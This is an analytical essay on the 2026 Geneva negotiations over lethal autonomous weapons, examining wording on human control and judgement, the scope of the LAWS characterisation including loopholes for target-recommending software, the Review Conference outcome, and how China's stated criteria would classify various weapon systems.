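Ireland proposed the main alternative. Its wording allowed control to be direct or indirect and did not require it to be constant. But people would have to retain the judgement needed to determine that the effects will be lawful, and "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Ireland wanted to prevent a single decision before activation from replacing human judgement indefinitely. Its delegate said that the longer a weapon operates, the longer the gap between a person's judgement of the situation and the weapon's use of force.

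Austria said it could not accept wording that implied a one-off authorisation in advance would be enough, and it wanted the text to mention changing circumstances and reassessment. Switzerland and Brazil said that a prior human assessment is not enough by itself. Egypt wanted judgement and control throughout the weapon's life cycle, and it regretted that the Chair had deleted the limit on the number of autonomous engagements, one of the few safeguards in the text that anyone could count and verify.

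Singapore answered Ireland with the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, so nobody is likely to be able to intervene meaningfully while the system is operating. It argued that a duty to give effect to human judgement throughout the operation would seem to require constant human control, which contradicts autonomy. Germany liked Ireland's proposal but suggested deleting its last words, "throughout the operation of the system", for a similar reason.

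Singapore is right about a single missile, but Ireland may not need a person to intervene against each one. A crew that can switch the system off between attacks, or when an airliner approaches, arguably still has the capacity Ireland describes, and Ireland said existing practice already meets its standard. Weapons that nobody can reach after launch are harder to justify. A commander's check of an area goes out of date as people move, and if her munition has no data link, she can't call it off and must rely on the judgement she made before launch. Ireland's full wording would probably rule this weapon out, but Germany's shorter version might allow it, because the commander could say she gave effect to her judgement in advance by keeping the search short.

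The deleted limit on engagements caused a similar split. Ireland and the ICRC wanted it back. Czechia replied that a system facing many incoming threats may need to fire many times in a very short period, so the number of engagements is by itself a poor indicator of whether the use is lawful. Italy feared that a cap on each system would just lead states to field more systems.

### What the Group adopted

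On 3 September the Chair circulated a revised draft that removed paragraph 34, on the manufacture and transfer of LAWS, and so moved the later paragraphs up by one. Further changes followed the next day. The list of measures was in paragraph 38 on 1 September, 37 on 3 September and 36 by the evening of adoption, so quotations from that week may easily have the wrong paragraph number.

According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the Chair removed the old paragraph 34 because some delegations wouldn't accept "shall", which is treaty language, and "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. Under the December version of this provision, states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring LAWS that nobody can use lawfully, with an exception for training and countermeasures. Austria, Brazil, Chile, New Zealand and others regretted its removal.

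On 4 September the Group stopped the clock, a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and adopted the report that night. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister announced an agreement among 128 states, which is the number of parties to the convention. Consensus means that no state in the room objected, which is weaker than 128 endorsements.

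A week later, the Chair presented the result to the committee preparing the Review Conference, the meeting at which the parties decide on future work. According to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the text included a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", a specification of how people exercise them, and relevant measures. His description and delegations' comments on the text before they adopted it show fairly well which delegations got the provisions they wanted.

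| Concern | Raised by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Human" should not qualify "control" | United States, Israel | Met: the report has "control and human judgment" |
| Refer to the law of armed conflict, not all international law | United States, India | Met |
| A system should not rewrite its own mission parameters | Italy, Germany | Largely met: a measure on this remains |
| One authorisation in advance should not be enough | Austria, Ireland | Unclear |
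| The measures should be compulsory | ICRC, Ireland, Egypt | Probably not met |
| States should not make or transfer LAWS that cannot be used lawfully | Austria, Chile, Cuba | Not met: the Chair deleted the paragraph |

States can read the same text differently, so it is hard to settle whether one-off authorisation is enough. Just before adoption, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated its understanding that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law and don't require constant direct human control at every phase. Nobody in the talks had asked for constant control, so this statement doesn't show whether a single decision is enough. Austria joined the consensus, which suggests that the text doesn't openly endorse one-off authorisation. But Austria also told the preparatory committee that the outcome was well below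 its expectations and that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute.

#### Are the measures mandatory?

Delegations disagreed all week about whether all of these measures are required. South Korea called them illustrative examples, and Czechia said they weren't a mandatory checklist. Canada didn't regard them as cumulative obligations, and India expected states to implement one or two of them, depending on the case. The ICRC replied that all of them are necessary for any autonomous weapon, although the details will vary, and that they are already a minimum. Some require only that users be able to act, for example by limiting the area or switching the weapon off, and none sets a maximum area or search time.

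The Chair's August proposal avoided verbs such as "must" and "should" and introduced the list of measures with "include inter alia", which lets each side keep its own reading. Türkiye's statement on the last evening suggests that the final version is no stricter. Türkiye listed the paragraphs that contain "must" (31, 32, 34, 37, 41 and 42) and insisted that each reflects only obligations a given state already has. It didn't name paragraph 36, which contains the measures, but said that its list wasn't complete.

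The measures are therefore probably illustrative. Even the paragraphs that use "must" are in a report, not a treaty, and the Group recommended only that the Review Conference endorse them without prejudice to later discussions. France and Portugal gave this as a reason for delegations to be flexible, and it likely helped the Group reach consensus.

### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon?

These provisions apply only to weapons that fit the Group's description of LAWS in paragraph 25. The delegates call this description a "characterisation" because a definition would sound like treaty law.

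The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS text describes one or more weapons integrated with other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The final version defines the system by what it "is capable of". The Chair recorded the Group's understanding that a system's design purpose and primary function don't matter, and that the Group had considered proposals to use those criteria and not adopted them. The Patriot air-defence system, which has both a manual and an automatic mode, is not excluded just because its designers mainly had the manual mode in mind. Nor is a system excluded because a particular use injures people or destroys objects without killing anyone.

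Subparagraph A then deals with what people decide in advance. A system still counts as a LAWS if people have determined only a set of potential targets or their characteristics. But it doesn't count if the personnel who plan, decide upon or carry out the attack have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets".

The second sentence is there because many ordinary missiles guide themselves. A gunner picks out a tank and fires, and the missile follows the tank without further help. Few people would call the missile an autonomous weapon, because the gunner chose the target.

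#### The trouble with "specific"

Delegates debated at length whether to write "group of specific targets" or "specific group of targets". The first wording would mean that a person has chosen every target in the group, while the second would mean that a person need only have chosen the group. The United Nations transcript for 31 August shows that Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia supported the first, which the ICRC had suggested. Bangladesh worried that under the second, the system could pick individual targets from a broader category.

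The Group kept the phrase "specific group of targets", but the Chair recorded that the personnel must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they approve only a category or class of targets, and the system determines which objects in that class to identify, select and engage, the system remains a LAWS.

Earlier in the week, Norway had given examples of how it read the exclusion. On its reading, one vehicle with a known number plate is a specific target. A convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group, even if nobody has singled out each tank, because the tanks are together in one place at one time. Norway did not count enemy combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield as a specific group, or everyone who shares the trait of being an enemy combatant.

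Brazil and Ireland saw a loophole in the exclusion. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to find a vehicle with a known number plate, and after six days it finds the vehicle outside a school. The weapon isn't a LAWS because she determined the specific target, even though she knew nothing about the circumstances in which it would strike. Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if personnel had also determined the circumstances of the engagement. The United States suggested "timing of attack" instead. Singapore thought nobody could determine circumstances in advance and proposed that personnel only take the anticipated ones into account, which Brazil rejected as too weak. Israel wanted no such condition, arguing that the human has already made the critical judgement by choosing the target. China also resisted making the moment of engagement a condition, because the definition would then cover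 old weapons that the target itself sets off.

The Chair's recorded understanding explains the exclusion only by who determined the targets, without mentioning when or in what circumstances, so the loophole may well remain. The loophole matters because the exclusion also applies to decision-support systems.

### One hundred names and one category

Suppose software combines phone records, movements and contacts to nominate 100 people as members of an armed group. An officer looks at and approves each name individually, and aircraft then attack each person separately.

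The arrangement is outside paragraph 25 for two reasons. First, the software only identifies people and perhaps selects them. It doesn't engage them, and a person intervenes before any engagement. Second, the officer has approved each specific target, so the second sentence of subparagraph A would seem to exclude the arrangement even if the software, the aircraft and their missiles were treated as one combination of components.

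Paragraph 25 concerns who determined the target, not how, so the time the officer takes makes no difference. If he spends ten minutes on each name, he needs 16 hours and 40 minutes for the list and might notice that one man shares a phone with his brother. If he spends five seconds on each, he can hardly read the names, and he finishes in just over eight minutes.

This conclusion holds even if the officer hasn't determined the target, because the system must also be capable of engaging targets without human intervention, and software that has to wait for an officer and a pilot isn't. One possible objection rests on the Chair's second sentence, which says that the personnel must "themselves" have determined the group. It's doubtful that an officer who spends five seconds on a name has determined anything, and one could say that the software determined the target and he let it pass. This is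 a reasonable reading of "determined", and it's close to what accounts of meaningful human control require.

The argument is stronger when the same list goes to an armed drone that could attack by itself but is set to wait for a click. The drone has the capability, which is what counts, so whether the system is a LAWS may depend on whether the click amounts to determining the target. The Chair's recorded understandings don't settle this. A government that wanted to stay outside the rules would say a click is enough, and the ordinary practice of many armed forces would support it.

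Suppose the officer approves the 100 names and a swarm of drones searches a city for them by face. Nobody approves the individual strikes. The swarm is a LAWS on Norway's reading, because the targets are scattered and don't form a specific group. On a looser reading of the Chair's words, the officer determined the group when he approved the names, so the swarm isn't a LAWS. Bangladesh's preferred wording, "group of specific targets", might have made the exclusion easier to claim here, since a person has approved every name. But the drones still match men in the street to names, and a mistaken identification would occur at that step.

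In the second basic case, the officer approves only a category, such as armed men at roadblocks in one district for the next six hours, and the drones choose whom to attack. This is clearly a LAWS under the Chair's recorded understanding. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition already in service, works in a similar way against radars. According to the Lieber Institute's August 2026 analysis, *Target Selection by Machines*, troops can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, dives on a match and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. People have decided that active hostile radars are military objectives, built the library and set how close a match must be, but the weapon finds the individual radar. *Target Selection by Machines* therefore concludes that the operator can't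 fully meet the duty to verify the target when activating the weapon.

The provisions on control and human judgment, limiting effects, and testing therefore all cover the drones at the roadblocks. None of them covers the list of 100 names, even though the two systems may use the same classifier, trained on the same data, and make the same mistakes.

This gives governments an awkward incentive, because adding an approval step, even a poor one, can take a system out of the characterisation. The December 2025 text also asks states to prevent and mitigate automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately, and to provide interfaces that people can understand. The United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 3 September shows that Peru welcomed the automation-bias provision, so it was still in the text a day before adoption. Automation bias is presumably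 most dangerous where a person approves a machine's suggestions one after another, and paragraph 25 leaves out that arrangement.

The narrow scope is deliberate, though not necessarily meant to mislead. The Group's mandate is for LAWS, and a text that covered every program that helps to find targets would cover much of modern military planning. States that objected to one adjective were unlikely to accept that. Existing humanitarian law applies to the officer with the list in any case, and he has a chance to refuse each name, whereas no one has that chance with the drones' victims. The delegates in Geneva didn't have to decide how much difference the officer's chance to refuse makes.

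At least one statement from the final session would in principle apply to an officer who reviews targets that software recommends. Czechia said that technical systems may recognise or classify objects, but that humans must make the legal assessment humanitarian law requires. If states took this seriously, the officer couldn't treat the software's recommendation as a finding that the target is lawful to attack.

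### Where states do discuss decision support

Other processes have a wider scope but even less legal force. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain. That subject isn't limited to weapons and clearly includes decision-support systems. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views.

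The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024, bring together governments, companies and researchers. About 60 states endorsed the Seoul summit's "Blueprint for Action", which calls for appropriate human involvement in military AI, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. Compliance is voluntary.

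The United States also has a Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which other governments can join. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States said the declaration's ten measures apply to the full range of military AI applications. On paper, it therefore covers both the list of names and the drones at the roadblocks, but it is no more binding than the Blueprint.

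There is thus a rough trade-off between how much the talks cover and how binding their results are likely to be. The talks with the best prospect of producing binding rules deal with weapons that attack by themselves, while those that include target recommendation have produced principles and promises. States may accept broad language in the latter because it requires little of them.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

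The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what should follow the report. Support for negotiations had been growing. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details of Elements* (2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted over 70, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties.

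In the UN General Assembly, the majority is much larger. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons with 164 votes in 2023, and later ones with 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. The latest, in October 2026, called on states to negotiate an instrument, and A News reports that 163 states supported it. Support has hardly changed in three years, so most of the remaining dispute concerns a small group of states that includes some of the most important military powers.

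Reuters reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States were among the states opposing a new binding instrument, arguing that existing law suffices. Russia repeated this position to the preparatory committee in September, saying it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. It called human control important but wanted to leave the forms and methods to each state. Türkiye said on the night of adoption that the Group's work should be neither a step towards a legally binding instrument nor the basis for one. Austria, by contrast, told the committee that after more than ten years, another mandate only to deliberate wouldn't resolve anything, and that the agreed elements should become the basis for a negotiating mandate.

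The result falls between these positions. The Group has two years to develop an instrument and is also to recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention. This goes further than the previous mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. But the parties didn't give the Group a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted concluded by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

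The states that want a treaty could pursue it in another forum, such as the General Assembly, which decides by vote. The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty that way in 2013, after three states had blocked consensus. Russia called discussion of LAWS in other forums counterproductive. A treaty without Russia or the United States would leave out two of the militaries it most needs to restrain, though supporters could reply that it might still set a standard by which others judge them.

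The content of the instrument is open too. The ICRC still wants it to include the kinds of bans and restrictions it proposed in 2021. It will probably not cover decision-support systems, because the mandate is for an instrument on LAWS. But the characterisation isn't final. Under subparagraph C of paragraph 25, it is without prejudice to future understandings, so states could still specify what an officer must know and do before they accept that the officer, not the software, determined the target.

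## What has China said about human control?

In a debate over word order in Geneva on 1 September 2026, China was among the states that wanted "human" to apply to control as well as judgment. It has asked for human control of AI weapons since at least 2021. But it didn't ask for "meaningful" human control in its papers of 2021 and 2022, and in 2016 it dismissed the phrase as vague. China mostly seems to use "human control" to mean that a person can stop a weapon, which is a much weaker requirement than having a person decide on each attack.

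### Two vague concepts and a narrow ban

In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), written for the CCW's Fifth Review Conference, China argued that states had to agree on what a lethal autonomous weapon is before they could usefully discuss anything else. The definition would have to cover the human role, which "cannot be replaced by such vague concepts as 'human judgement' or 'meaningful human control'". The Pentagon preferred the first term and campaigners preferred the second. China wanted a "strict definition" instead, but didn't offer one.

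In the rest of the paper, China doubted that autonomous weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, said they couldn't make proportionate decisions, and expected them to make wars easier to start and more frequent. It thought states' existing legal reviews of new weapons couldn't solve the problem because they vary from state to state and have no binding legal force. It therefore supported a binding protocol on the use of LAWS, similar to the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. That protocol, which the CCW's parties adopted in 1995, bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not their development.

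China submitted another position paper to the GGE in April 2018. According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, this one left out the support for a binding protocol and stressed only "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms". A few days later, China seemed to change course again. CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) reports that on 13 April the delegation said it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning fully autonomous lethal weapons, but stressed that the ban would be "limited to use only". The same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) still counted China among 26 states that supported a ban.

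These positions are awkward together, but they don't strictly contradict each other, because a state can develop a weapon that it would like everyone to promise not to use. The ban would also have covered few weapons, because China had just proposed a definition of LAWS with five essential features, which *China's position on autonomous weapons* sets out. The feature that concerns human involvement is autonomy, by which China meant that nobody intervenes in or controls the weapon from the start of its task to the end. If a person intervened at any point, the weapon arguably wasn't a LAWS.

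### Human control of "relevant weapon systems"

In December 2021, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented a paper on military AI to the Sixth Review Conference. According to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*, he called on countries, "especially great powers", to exercise restraint in developing AI weapons.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs addressed human control in one sentence of its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). The official English text says that relevant "weapon systems must be under human control" and that states must make efforts "to ensure human suspension at any time". Elsewhere, the paper says states should implement "necessary human-machine interaction" across a weapon's life cycle, taking into account the combat environment and the weapon's characteristics. They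 should also regard the human as "the final subject of responsibility", set up a way to hold people accountable, and train operators.

China's position paper doesn't use the word "meaningful" or define control. "Must" is firm language for a position paper, but "necessary" lets each state decide how much interaction it needs.

The paper is about military AI in general, but its sentence on control covers only weapon systems. An officer who approves a software-generated list of names isn't operating an autonomous weapon, so the sentence probably doesn't apply to the software. The principle of final responsibility could apply to the officer. It would make him answerable if he approved the wrong man, but it wouldn't require anyone to give him the time or evidence to notice the mistake.

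### The two categories of 2022

The following summer, China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. The UN issued the paper only in English, and China (2022) had labelled the July version "Unofficial Translation", so it's unwise to draw strong conclusions from a single English word.

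An unacceptable autonomous weapon has these basic characteristics:

- Lethality: "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means".
- Autonomy: "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task".
- Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, "there is no way to terminate the operation".
- Indiscriminate killing: the device carries out its mission of killing and maiming "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
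- Evolution: by interacting with its environment, the device learns autonomously and expands its functions and capabilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

These features are almost word for word those China listed in 2018, when it used them to define LAWS and so left any weapon with an off switch out of the discussion. In 2022 China used them to identify the worst class of autonomous weapons, and accepted that the others also needed some regulation. It treated the definition of LAWS as a separate matter, suggesting that states focus on "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload".

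China's wording leaves some doubt about how many of the five features a weapon must have to count as unacceptable. It introduces them with "should include but not limited to", which could make the list a set of examples. But the next paragraph says that weapons with "all of the five characteristics" clearly carry significant humanitarian risks, and China suggests a legal prohibition on "such weapons systems", again on the model of blinding lasers. A weapon with four of the features might still be unacceptable in a looser sense, but the paper doesn't propose banning it. If a weapon must have every feature, "not limited to" could even make the ban narrower, because a weapon would also need any features that states added.

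#### What makes a weapon acceptable

China says an acceptable weapon may have "a high degree of autonomy" as long as it is "always under human control". It explains that this means people can use the weapon "in a secure, credible, reliable and manageable manner" and suspend it at any time, and that the weapon complies with the basic principles of humanitarian law, such as distinction, proportionality and precaution.

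Only the second part describes a power that someone has while the weapon operates. The explanation doesn't require this person to know why the weapon has picked a target, which was Article 36's first condition for meaningful control. The person who presses "fire" every time a light comes on could easily satisfy China's second part, since he can stop at any time.

The third part is an odd test of human control because it concerns how the weapon behaves. A weapon that attacked only lawful targets would pass even if no one was watching it. China could reply that lawful results protect civilians better than correct procedure does. But the ICRC, which also puts effects first, expects users to anticipate and limit those effects. The Chinese terms "reliable" and "manageable" cover some of this, but they don't specify what a commander has to foresee.

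The paper also leaves regulation of acceptable weapons largely to national governments: "Countries should decide on their own specific measures and implementation mechanism". It repeats two measures from 2021, training and "necessary human-machine interaction". In 2016, China had objected to relying on national weapons reviews because they differ between countries and don't bind anyone. By 2022, it was recommending national measures with much the same defects, at least for every weapon outside the banned class.

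#### Is reconnaissance part of the killing chain?

One passage is relevant to AI that finds or recommends targets. China says a weapon system's autonomy won't lead to humanitarian concerns if it isn't used "in the killing chain", and gives the example of drones used for intelligence and reconnaissance. Two paragraphs later, it describes the killing chain as including "observation, orientation, decision, action and other critical links".

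If a reconnaissance drone's software labels a crane lorry as a missile launcher and a commander then attacks the lorry, the drone's observation was the first link in the killing chain. Some reconnaissance therefore belongs in the killing chain according to China's own list, although China's example suggests it doesn't. China may have meant drones that gather general information, not ones that supply targets for a strike. But it doesn't draw that distinction, and a government could cite the example to argue that target-finding software raises no humanitarian problem as long as something else fires.

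### Where "meaningful" comes from

Commentators often give China's position a stronger label than China does. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), for instance, describes China as holding a clear line that these systems must stay under "Meaningful Human Control". It quotes no Chinese text that uses that phrase, and the Chinese wording it does quote is "always under human control". It also attributes to China the idea of "appropriate" human involvement, which isn't in the 2022 paper, where the nearest phrase is "necessary human-machine interaction".

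Attributing "meaningful human control" to China may be harmless shorthand. The commentary defines the term as sufficient human oversight, judgment and accountability over critical functions, and a sympathetic reader could find most of that in the 2021 and 2022 papers together. But Article 36 chose the word "meaningful" to rule out cases like the man with the fire button. Using the term for China's position therefore implies that China has accepted a requirement for understanding, which the 2022 explanation does not contain.

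The commentary is better supported on the substance of China's position. It also reads the five features as cumulative, meaning a weapon must have all five to meet the threshold, and says that China kept this threshold through the GGE's 2025 sessions. In its view, the position fits human supervision "on the loop" better than human approval of every target.

### Nuclear decisions and the REAIM declaration

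For nuclear weapons, China has endorsed something closer to humans keeping the final decision. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them.

In Lima, China promised human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while its Geneva papers discuss control over the weapon system. A person could control a system in the Geneva sense by watching it and being able to stop it, but that wouldn't satisfy the Lima statement if the system had started the attack. The statement doesn't specify how far leaders may rely on AI for warning or advice, or what they have to know before they decide. This promise is also much easier to make about nuclear weapons than about drones, because nuclear decisions are very rare and belong to the most senior leaders, who are unlikely to want to share them with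 a machine. The same promise for every conventional attack would rule out many of the weapons that China calls acceptable.

China has been less willing to join broader declarations. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that 35 of the 85 countries at the 2026 REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, and that China and the United States did not. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the summit, China's delegate, Li Chijiang, said countries should ensure that relevant weapon systems "always remain under human control". He also said China would advance "military intelligentization", its term for bringing AI into the armed forces.

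China evidently refused for reasons other than opposition to human control as a principle. Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, suggests that it had doubts about vague phrases such as "responsible use", saw nothing in the declaration to offset the advantages of states that developed the technology early, and wanted room to develop its own. These are Jin's explanations, not the government's, but the first is plausible because China complained about the word "responsible" again in Geneva later that year.

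### What China asked for on 1 September 2026

China spoke twice that day, in the morning on what counts as a LAWS and in the afternoon on the human role. Speech-recognition software produced the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session from an interpreter's English, and parts of China's statement are garbled.

China's delegate said that human control should be "a core element" of the main provision. The delegate called judgment very important but said it was "embedded" in control. The delegate added that China could still support Pakistan, Mexico and the African states in returning to the original order, "human judgment and control".

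Pakistan argued that people set a weapon's area, duration and target profile, so control is always human and the text should say so. It agreed with the African group that judgment comes first and guides control. China supported the same wording for a different reason. If judgment is already part of control, a requirement of human control covers both, and mentioning judgment separately is a concession to other delegations. The distinction probably did not arise from interpreting between languages, since Chinese has separate terms for the two ideas. A Chinese-language study from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, uses 人类判断 for "human judgement" and 人类控制 for "human control", and notes that the United States was early to use "human judgement" instead of "human control" in Geneva.

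On word order, then, China opposed the United States and Israel. It was much closer to them on the measures that would give the words practical effect. It asked the Chair to weaken all four of the provisions it discussed:

| Provision in the Chair's proposal | China's request |
|---|---|
| Responsible chain of command, with a human assessment of legal obligations | Delete everything after "in particular"; "responsible" is subjective, though China could accept it |
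| Limits on types of target, duration, area and scale of operation | Keep only types of target |
| No change to mission parameters without human authorisation | Concerns about the wording, with no replacement offered |
| Ability to deactivate the weapon | Build in deactivation and self-destruction "as needed" during development |

China opposed the limits on time and area, arguing that lawfulness depends on whether an attack respects distinction and, apparently, precaution (the transcript has "prevention"), and that forces can achieve this in different ways in different battles. This is true but incomplete. A commander's check for civilians goes out of date, and a list that mentions only types of target leaves out the limits on time and area that guard against this.

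On the first provision, the delegate said that countries understand responsibility differently and that legal obligations are "internal affairs", for which there can't be a uniform standard. But humanitarian law is a common standard, and China itself says autonomous weapons must comply with it. The delegate may only have meant that each state organises its own chain of command and legal advice, which few would dispute. If he meant more, it's hard to see what an international instrument could require.

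China feared that the third provision would amount to constant human control, because it would prevent people from authorising a weapon in advance to adjust its own mission. Israel had a similar worry about updates within limits that people had already set. A weapon can change its route within such limits without exceeding anyone's expectations, so these adjustments aren't quite the "evolution" that China would ban. But it is difficult to check that the weapon stays within the limits.

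The fourth request fits least well with China's earlier papers. In 2021 China wanted people to be able to suspend weapons "at any time", and in 2022 it made this part of the meaning of human control. In September 2026 it proposed that "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities should be incorporated as needed". Its delegate gave the example of a small weapon that deactivates automatically when it loses its connection. Automatic deactivation may be a sensible safeguard, but it doesn't let a person suspend the weapon, and "as needed" would let designers decide that some weapons need no such mechanism. China also supported keeping the statement that human judgment and control don't mean constant control. That doesn't explain the change, because a weapon that isn't under constant control can still be required to have a working off switch.

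#### The moment of engagement

The morning's dispute was about which weapons the text should cover. The Chair had suggested that a weapon would fall outside paragraph 25 only if people had determined both its specific target and the moment of engagement. According to the United Nations transcript, China objected that weapons that "can be activated passively" have existed since the First World War, and their operators can't know exactly when they will go off. China said the timing condition would therefore make the definition cover many weapons that aren't autonomous.

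China proposed saying, as a compromise, that the moment of engagement "may also be taken into account depending on operational context". If delegates couldn't agree on that, it preferred to delete the reference.

The example of old weapons is weaker than it sounds. Someone who lays an ordinary mine usually hasn't determined the specific target either, so the exclusion wouldn't cover the mine with or without the extra condition. If a simple mine falls outside the definition, it's because the mine doesn't identify or select a target. China's objection works better for a guided weapon sent after one known vehicle, because the person who sends it knows the target but can't know exactly when the strike will happen. Even so, the compromise wouldn't have settled much, because if states may consider the moment of the strike but don't have to, two states could classify the same weapon differently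 and both be right.

### When are conditions "mature"?

In October 2025, China told the UN General Assembly's First Committee that it supports negotiating a binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) "when the conditions are mature" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025). It said states should first seek consensus on "the relevant working characterisations and the scope of the regulation". The Lieber Institute quotes a 2024 Chinese statement that set nearly the same condition, "when conditions are ripe".

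In 2016, China already called an agreed definition a precondition for other discussions, but it also supported developing a protocol without attaching a condition about maturity. The 2022 paper gives the main argument for settling the definition first, which is that much of the technology has civilian as well as military uses, so a discussion without clear limits will spread to more subjects and cause more disagreement between states. It's also reasonable for a government to want to know which of its weapons a ban would cover before it negotiates one.

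The argument against waiting is that negotiators can agree on a definition as part of a treaty. And because the CCW works by consensus, any state that isn't ready can block agreement on a characterisation and then cite the lack of one as a reason to wait. China hasn't said who decides when conditions are mature.

On 6 November, a week after the October statement, the First Committee voted on the resolution urging states to complete the elements of an instrument before the Review Conference. The Lieber Institute reports that China abstained, while the United States and Russia voted against. The abstention is consistent with China wanting a treaty in principle but not yet, and preferring to deal with the subject in Geneva rather than in the General Assembly.

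China set out its preference for Geneva in its *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW parties that same month. In it, China calls the CCW "the most appropriate forum" and asks for substantive progress as soon as possible. (China also helped pay for ten delegates to attend the GGE's final session, according to the United Nations.) The paper does not mention human control. It refers to the principles of "people centered" and "AI for good" (以人为本 and 智能向善 in the Chinese version, *工作文件*, 2025). The first principle concerns whose interests the technology should serve, not who controls it.

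The two language versions of the paper also differ on what the CCW is for. In English, it is a platform for "exploring and agreeing on possible recommendations on options" related to LAWS technology. In Chinese, it is a platform for 规范 the military application of that technology, a verb China translates as "regulating" in the title of its 2021 paper. The Chinese wording therefore suggests a somewhat stronger commitment to rules than the English, which is the version most delegates read. The English may follow the cautious language of the Group's mandates.

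By the end of 2026, part of China's condition had arguably been met. The GGE's report contains a characterisation of LAWS. The report also uses the phrase "control and human judgment", in the order China had opposed on 1 September. China could have blocked the report over either point but evidently didn't. It can still say that the characterisation is provisional and that states haven't agreed on the scope of regulation.

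The Group's new two-year mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, so China doesn't have to choose yet. This is close to the order of work China has asked for. If the Group recommends a binding protocol in 2028, China will have to say whether conditions are mature and whether it wants the protocol to cover more than weapons with all five of the features China lists.

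## What would the Chinese criteria forbid, and what would they allow?

China's 2022 proposal would ban autonomous weapons that are lethal, uncontrolled, unstoppable, indiscriminate and able to evolve. The ban would cover almost nothing if a weapon must have all five features, but if one is enough, it would cover almost every autonomous weapon, including those that China calls acceptable.

### Five cases

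Consider how the features apply to these systems:

- A ship's air-defence gun in automatic mode, with an operator who can turn it off.
- A loitering munition that searches for armoured vehicles. Its operator can call it off by radio until it dives.
- The same munition without a data link. Nobody can reach it after launch.
- A swarm of 40 drones. A commander approves one attack on armoured vehicles across a whole district, and the drones divide the targets among themselves. She can recall the swarm, but only all of it at once.
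- A decision-support system that nominates targets. An officer approves each one before an aircraft attacks.

China's paper doesn't classify particular weapons, so the entries below are inferences from its wording.

| System | Lethal payload | No human control | No way to stop it | Kills regardless of target | Learns beyond expectations | If all five are needed | If one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
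| Air-defence gun on automatic | Yes | No | No | No | No | Allowed | Banned |
| Munition with recall | Yes | No | No | No | No | Allowed | Banned |
| Munition without a data link | Yes | Yes, after launch | Yes | No | No | Allowed | Banned |
| Swarm with one approval | Yes | Probably not | No | No | Possibly | Allowed | Banned |
| Software with an approving officer | No | No | No | No | Possibly | Allowed | Probably allowed |

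Some of these entries depend on how the criteria are read. The munition without a data link lacks human control only if its task begins at launch. If the task includes planning, a person chose the area and the type of target. But on that reading hardly any weapon would lack human control, because someone always decides to use it. A self-destruct timer would also change this munition's entry under "no way to stop it", at least on a literal reading, because the timer ends the operation even though no person can.

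The swarm and the software might both learn. A program that learns in training and stays fixed in the field doesn't meet the criterion. If the program keeps updating itself in the field, whether it meets the criterion depends on what people expected it to do, and China doesn't specify whether those people are the designers or the commander. The criterion is also hard to apply before a weapon enters service, because nobody can list its unexpected behaviors in advance. China invited "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution", so it may have seen the problem.

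The decision-support system has no payload of its own. If the aircraft and its missile counted as part of the system, the "one is enough" reading would ban ordinary air strikes. China wanted the talks to focus on weapons platforms that carry a lethal payload, so software that only recommends targets probably falls outside the proposal.

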